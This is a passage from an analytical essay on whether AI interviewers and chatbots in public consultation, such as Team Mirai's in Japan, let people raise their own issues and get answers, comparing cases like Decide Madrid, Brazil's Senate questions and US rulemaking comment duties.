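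Noveck's last standard depends on what officials do after reading the summary. She warns that consultation without a link to action becomes "performative listening" and breeds cynicism. To meet this standard, Team Mirai would have to state beside each of its thirteen findings whether that finding changed the party's position on the bill, and why.

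## Whether interviewees can raise their own issues and get an answer

In a forty-minute session on 18 October 2025 about the size of the Diet, Team Mirai's AI interviewer kept returning to questions about the structure of parliament. Schneier and Sanders report that the interviewee eventually pushed back against these questions, arguing instead that the Diet had to show it could reform and that reducing its own size would be a way of doing so that the public could easily understand.

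A poll would count this person as a supporter of the bill, but the number of seats may matter little to them. They might be just as satisfied if members of the Diet proved they could reform themselves in some other way, such as by disclosing more about their funding. That would not satisfy a supporter who thinks the Diet is too big to hold a proper debate. A politician looking for a compromise would want to know which of these reasons a supporter had.

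### Recording an issue nobody asked about

The software would have to detect that the point about reform was more than an answer to the last question before it could treat it as a new issue. The checks in *AInterviewer* cover only how people answer the guide's own questions. A designer could add a check for whether the person has raised something the guide leaves out. When someone has, the interviewer would ask what they want done about it and record the reply in their own words, outside the existing categories.

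Recording an issue that an interviewee raises would preserve it in a single transcript. To find out whether other people share it, somebody would have to compare it with the other interviews and ask later interviewees about it. The interviewee can get an answer only if the issue reaches someone who can act on it.

A language model can identify some of the problems behind people's suggestions afterwards, at low cost. Nishio, who analysed data for Team Mirai, used one on suggestions sent in for the party's 2025 manifesto. Someone who proposes a bus at ten o'clock, for example, may be worried about losing an evening job, and the party could solve that problem in other ways. *Regular Hearing AI Development* (2025) reports that the model found 18,967 problems in 9,688 suggestions, for about $32.

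But the model had to guess these problems from the text. Nishio's *Policy Pullic Utilization Project* (2025) argues that the AI should have asked people what problem they felt while it was still talking to them. The chat logs might have held better clues than the finished suggestions, but Nishio was concerned that people had not given permission for that use. An interviewer that asks directly doesn't have to guess or use the logs without permission, and the person can correct it on the spot.

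### Who can start a topic, and who must reply

Organisers have tried several ways of letting people raise their own issues, most of them without an AI interviewer. They differ in how much people can put on the agenda and in whether anybody has to respond:

| Arrangement | Who can start a topic | Who must reply |
|---|---|---|
| Team Mirai's AI interviews | The party | Nobody |
| Suggestions for Team Mirai's manifesto | Anyone | Nobody, though people can see whether the party accepts a suggestion |
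| Bowling Green's online town hall | Any resident, on the future of the area | Nobody |
| Decide Madrid, the city's proposal website | Any resident with an account | The city, if 1 percent of the population supports the proposal |
| Questions to committees of Brazil's Senate | The Senate chooses the hearing, and anyone can send a question for it | Nobody, though senators respond to most questions |
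| US federal rulemaking | The agency chooses the proposal, and anyone can comment on it | The agency, if the comment is significant |

### Team Mirai's policy suggestions

Team Mirai's manifesto for the July 2025 election provides unusually good figures on what happens to people's own suggestions. Anyone could tell a chatbot called Idobata what they wanted to change, which turned the conversation into a proposed amendment and filed it on GitHub, a website where programmers suggest changes to one another's work. People who knew how to use GitHub could also file amendments themselves. Takahiro Anno, the party's founder, decided which to accept.

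Schneier and Sanders report that version 1.0 of the manifesto received about 9,700 suggestions, 98 percent of them through the chatbot. The party accepted 348, of which 190 came from the chatbot. It therefore accepted about 2 percent of the roughly 9,500 chatbot suggestions and very roughly 80 percent (158) of the 200 or so that came through other channels.

The 80 percent figure is shaky because it depends on a rounded number for the chatbot's share of suggestions. If the true share was 97.5 percent, about 240 suggestions came by other routes and the party accepted 65 percent of them. If it was 98.3 percent, the party accepted nearly all of them. Nishio's *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025), written two days after the election, gives another count of 8,559 chatbot suggestions, of which the party accepted 192, again about 2 percent. If the rest of the 9,700 total came by other routes, there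 were more than 1,100 of them and the party accepted only about 14 percent. The two counts may cover different dates. On any of these figures, the party accepted a much higher share of suggestions from outside the chatbot than from the chatbot.

The suggestions made through the chatbot were not necessarily worse ideas. Filing an amendment on GitHub takes some skill, and anyone who does it has probably read the manifesto and worked out which sentence to change. According to *colab conf*, an attendee's notes on a talk by Anno, GitHub had limited participation in his 2024 campaign to a technical minority. That campaign accepted 85 of 104 suggestions, or 82 percent. Some of the accepted changes were technical updates rather than new policies, and the same may be true of those submitted without the chatbot in 2025.

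The chatbot also made it easy for many people to suggest the same thing, and a party can add a policy only once. Nishio counted 95 further suggestions that the policy team closed with a note of thanks after combining related ideas. Including them raises the chatbot's rate to a little over 3 percent. Team Mirai's volunteer app also awards points for policy suggestions, which may encourage people to send them in without much thought.

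A 2 percent acceptance rate can still be an improvement. The chatbot produced more than twice as many accepted changes as the whole 2024 campaign, and it let people who had never heard of GitHub take part. But about 9,300 chatbot suggestions did not lead to an accepted amendment of their own, and neither count shows how many of the people who made them were told why.

A party may listen to a suggestion and turn it down. In the February 2026 election, the major parties promised to cut the sales tax. Sanders and Schneier report that Team Mirai reviewed dozens of public suggestions on the tax and decided to keep it as it was. It proposed a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions instead. Anno explained that this would mean less relief from high prices in the short term but steady funding for essential programmes. Anyone who had asked for a tax cut could at least read that argument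 and vote for another party.

### The RSV vaccine

When Schneier and Sanders asked Anno for a meaningful change that came from the public, he cited a suggestion about respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can cause pneumonia in infants. In July 2024, during Anno's campaign for governor of Tokyo, a GitHub user proposed public funding for an RSV vaccine that pregnant women take to protect their babies. A day later, the user could see that Anno had added the proposal to his platform.

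Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Regular RSV Vaccinations* (2026) reported that Japan would add the vaccine to its routine programme on 1 April 2026, 21 months after the suggestion, with public funds covering most of the cost. It is the programme's first vaccine for mothers.

The government was already working on this change in health policy before the citizen suggested it, so it would be misleading to credit the change to one person. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *小児におけるRSウイルス感染症の予防について* (2025) shows that Japan approved the vaccine in January 2024 and that the ministry's expert panel began discussing it on 14 March, four months before the suggestion. Pharma Japan (2026) lists a headline from 8 March 2024 about an expert urging public funding. The panel then heard from the manufacturers, commissioned a review of the evidence and concluded in October 2025 that the vaccine was effective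 and good value. Anno lost the 2024 election and did not enter parliament until the panel had been working for more than a year.

The suggestion changed a candidate's platform, but there is no sign that it changed the government's decision. That is still a success for a system meant to improve a manifesto. The user raised an issue that nobody had asked about and quickly got a public answer from the person with the power to give it. However, the user wrote the suggestion on GitHub before the chatbot existed, so no AI drew it out. Anno could also add the vaccine to the platform without yet having to find the money for it, whereas a transit board that restores two late buses has to pay for them that winter.

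### Bowling Green and Madrid

In Bowling Green, Kentucky, residents supplied the content of a month-long online consultation about the future of the fast-growing city and its surrounding county. Google's incubator Jigsaw and a local consultancy ran the consultation, in which residents wrote short ideas and others voted on them. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports that nearly 8,000 people took part, submitting 3,940 ideas and casting more than a million votes. AI then turned the results into a public report.

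The organisers chose the broad subject, but within it residents could raise topics that no official had thought of and learn their neighbours' opinions. Participants cast an average of at least 125 votes each, so they must have spent much of their time considering what others had written, whereas in a one-to-one interview they would have spent all of it on their own views. However, people had little room to give reasons in a one-line idea, and nobody asked them to explain.

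It is harder to establish what Bowling Green's officials did with the ideas. Jigsaw calls the insights "actionable" but does not report any action. In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck quotes local leaders as saying that the summary helped them "more accurately represent the community". That is encouraging, but a resident who proposed a new bus route would want to know whether the city would run it.

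Madrid went further in principle, because its website, Decide Madrid, gave residents a way to get a decision on their own proposals. Noveck reports that more than 460,000 residents opened accounts in the first seven years and submitted over 28,000 proposals. The city has enacted one of them. A proposal needed the support of 1 percent of the population, and more than a year passed between submission and final consideration.

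Madrid has over three million people, so a proposal needed more than 30,000 supporters to reach 1 percent. For all 28,000 proposals to reach that number, each account holder would have had to support about 1,800 of them. The residents' freedom to start any topic therefore worked against them, since every new proposal competed for the same supporters. A success rate of one in 28,000 suggests that the procedure was at fault, though many proposals may also have been impractical or outside the city's powers. Noveck blames the design and says it squandered trust.

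A high signature threshold makes some sense when passing it commits a government to serious consideration, but much less as a condition for getting any reply. The 400 people who signed the hypothetical petition for late buses would have had no hope of getting signatures from 1 percent of a large city, and most of its residents never use that route. A council could give a short written answer to any petition with a few hundred signatures and keep the high threshold for a binding vote.

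Since 2015, Brazil's Senate has let people send questions for the witnesses at committee hearings, online or by a free telephone line. Staff sort the questions by topic and pass on the most relevant, and the committee's chair decides which to use. According to Noveck, people sent 69,000 questions to 440 hearings in 2024, and senators responded to about 90 percent. That is more than 150 questions per hearing, so many of the responses must have covered several questions together or come outside the hearing.

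The Senate still sets the main agenda by choosing the hearing topics, and a response to a question doesn't change a law. But the questions arrive when senators need them, and an official told Noveck that committee chairs now ask for the list if it is late. Staff also write to people, such as teachers or farmers, who have taken part on related subjects before, which increases participation three- to fourfold.

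### Legal duties to respond

Team Mirai and Brazil's senators respond largely by choice, but the law sometimes requires public bodies to consider what people tell them and explain their decisions.

British courts apply four rules known as the Gunning principles, after a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. A public body that consults people must:

1. do so while its proposals are still at a formative stage
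2. give enough reasons for the proposals to let people consider them intelligently
3. allow adequate time for people to respond
4. conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

The first principle limits when an agency can consult. An agency that has already cut a bus route cannot satisfy it by asking people six months later how they are getting on. The second principle can also affect which options people get to discuss. In 2014, the UK Supreme Court ruled that Haringey, another London borough, had consulted unlawfully about cutting a local tax discount for poorer residents. Its documents had implied that there was no alternative, although the council could have raised taxes, cut services or used its reserves. The court did not order a new consultation, so the residents who brought the case won but did not get another chance to be heard on that scheme.

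Conscientious consideration does not require officials to agree with respondents or reply to each one personally. It is unclear how a court would apply the fourth principle if officials had read only an AI summary. The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* asks what audit standards would convince a court in such a case. The institute, which advises British public bodies, wants them to say where they used AI and how staff checked its work, and to explain how public input shaped each decision or why it did not.

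American law comes closer to a duty to reply. When a federal agency wants to make a regulation, it normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments, and courts have held that it must respond to the significant ones. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match them with the agencies' responses. They could link only about 18 percent of comments to a response, but many comments are copies of a campaign group's template. When the researchers sorted near-identical comments into sets, 27 to 87 percent of the sets received a response, depending on the agency.

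Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. Some comments also seem to have influenced the final text. When an agency added a provision, its wording directly took up 26 percent of the comments the researchers matched to it. An agency may sometimes have had the same idea independently, and the matching works better for some agencies than for others. Even so, the comments had far more visible influence than Aaronson and Moreno found when an American agency consulted people about AI models outside this procedure.

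The duty to answer comments helps most when a comment raises a point that the agency would struggle to justify dismissing in court. A hospital that shows how a rule would close its night clinic can expect an answer, but someone who just calls the rule a disgrace cannot. An AI interviewer could help people by asking for the details that make a complaint hard to dismiss.

Commenters still have to respond to a proposal that the agency has chosen. American law partly makes up for this by giving people the right to petition an agency to make, change or repeal a rule, and an agency that refuses must normally give at least a brief reason. The duties to respond to comments and to explain refusals don't automatically cover AI interviews that an agency commissions as research. The agency could bring the interviews under the duty to respond to comments by entering the transcripts into the record of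 comments on a proposal. Political parties and companies have no comparable obligation to the people they interview.

### Which remedies have people tried?

The simplest change to an interview is to begin with an open question, before the person knows what the commissioning body wants to discuss. The transit agency could ask what one thing would most improve daily life in the area. Wuttke and colleagues tried a milder version, in which they chose migration as the subject but opened with a broad question about it. This brought out concerns that a standard survey had missed.

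Noveck has reason to doubt that open questions are enough. She served on a presidential transition team that invited Americans to propose ideas for the first hundred days. The team received 44,000 and had no way to find the good ones. In her experience, asking people what they think produces "broad sentiment", while asking them for evidence or for the effect of a particular clause produces knowledge that officials can use. She founded a project in which the US Patent Office asked the public whether an invention was new and received useful technical information.

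An AI interviewer can combine the two approaches by letting people choose the subject and then asking for specific facts, which a paper form cannot easily do. For example, it can let the cleaner bring up the late buses, then ask which night she was last stranded, what it cost her and what time a bus would need to leave. No experiment has yet shown that officials act on such interviews more often than on ordinary ones.

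A commissioning body can also let people raise issues whenever they want by running a permanent channel. Boston opened one to the public in autumn 2025, using a tool built by Noveck's students. Residents type in a complaint or idea, and an AI assistant asks clarifying questions. The software then sorts the comment and sends it to the right place, using categories that Boston designed for feedback on permits. This is close to an AI interview that the resident starts. Noveck doesn't say how many people have used the tool or what the city changed as a result.

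The hospital cleaner could use such a line at ten at night while waiting for a taxi. But it would mostly attract people who were ready to complain anyway, so the agency would still need to interview a random sample. Complaints made on the line could supply questions for those interviews. For example, if twelve residents raised a problem in March, the agency could ask 3,000 people about it in April.

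Letting a panel of residents write the interview guide would give them more control over the agenda. The best-documented AI interview programmes have not tried this. The closest example is the budget process in Yanjin County, China, where randomly selected citizens can add items. A transit agency could draw twenty residents by lot, show them the past year's petitions and complaints, and let them write half of the questions. The agency would have to promise not to remove any of these questions, because otherwise the panel would only be advising it.

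If an agency saved money by having a language model imagine what residents would raise, the resulting interview guide would probably leave out complaints the agency had not thought of. Spangher and colleagues tested something similar by asking models how proposed regulations should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched what people had said. The models' comments were more general, with fewer citations and less personal experience. Most models produced feedback that agreed most often with government and industry commenters and least often with labour unions, and instructing them to adopt a persona did not solve the problem.

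Bowling Green's method may be a better way to keep costs down. Residents could first post and vote on ideas online, and the ideas with the most support could go into the interview guide. Votes alone would leave out the late buses, because most people never ride them, so the agency could reserve some questions for ideas that matter a lot to a small group.

Published transcripts, such as Team Mirai's, let outsiders look for issues that the official summary missed. The party's manifesto suggestions are also in a public archive, so a critic could repeat Nishio's analysis for $32. But publication helps an interviewee get an answer only if a journalist, an opponent or a campaign group takes up the issue.

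The last remedy is a promise to reply by a fixed date. Before the first interview, the transit agency could announce that its board will respond on 1 March to the ten most common requests, and to any rarer one that involves losing a job or missing medical care. For each, the board would say yes or no, give the reason and name the official responsible. The agency could answer similar requests together, as American agencies already do with comments, and use software to send each answer to everyone who raised the issue, so it would not have to write 3,000 letters.

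People who raised their own issues have received answers where replying was part of somebody's job. Anno answered the RSV suggestion in a day, and American agencies respond to comments on proposed rules because a court may strike down a rule if they don't. A deadline would at least require the transit board to reply. It would help little if software also wrote the answers, because a language model could easily thank the cleaner for her comments about evening travel, but only the board can tell her whether the buses are coming back.
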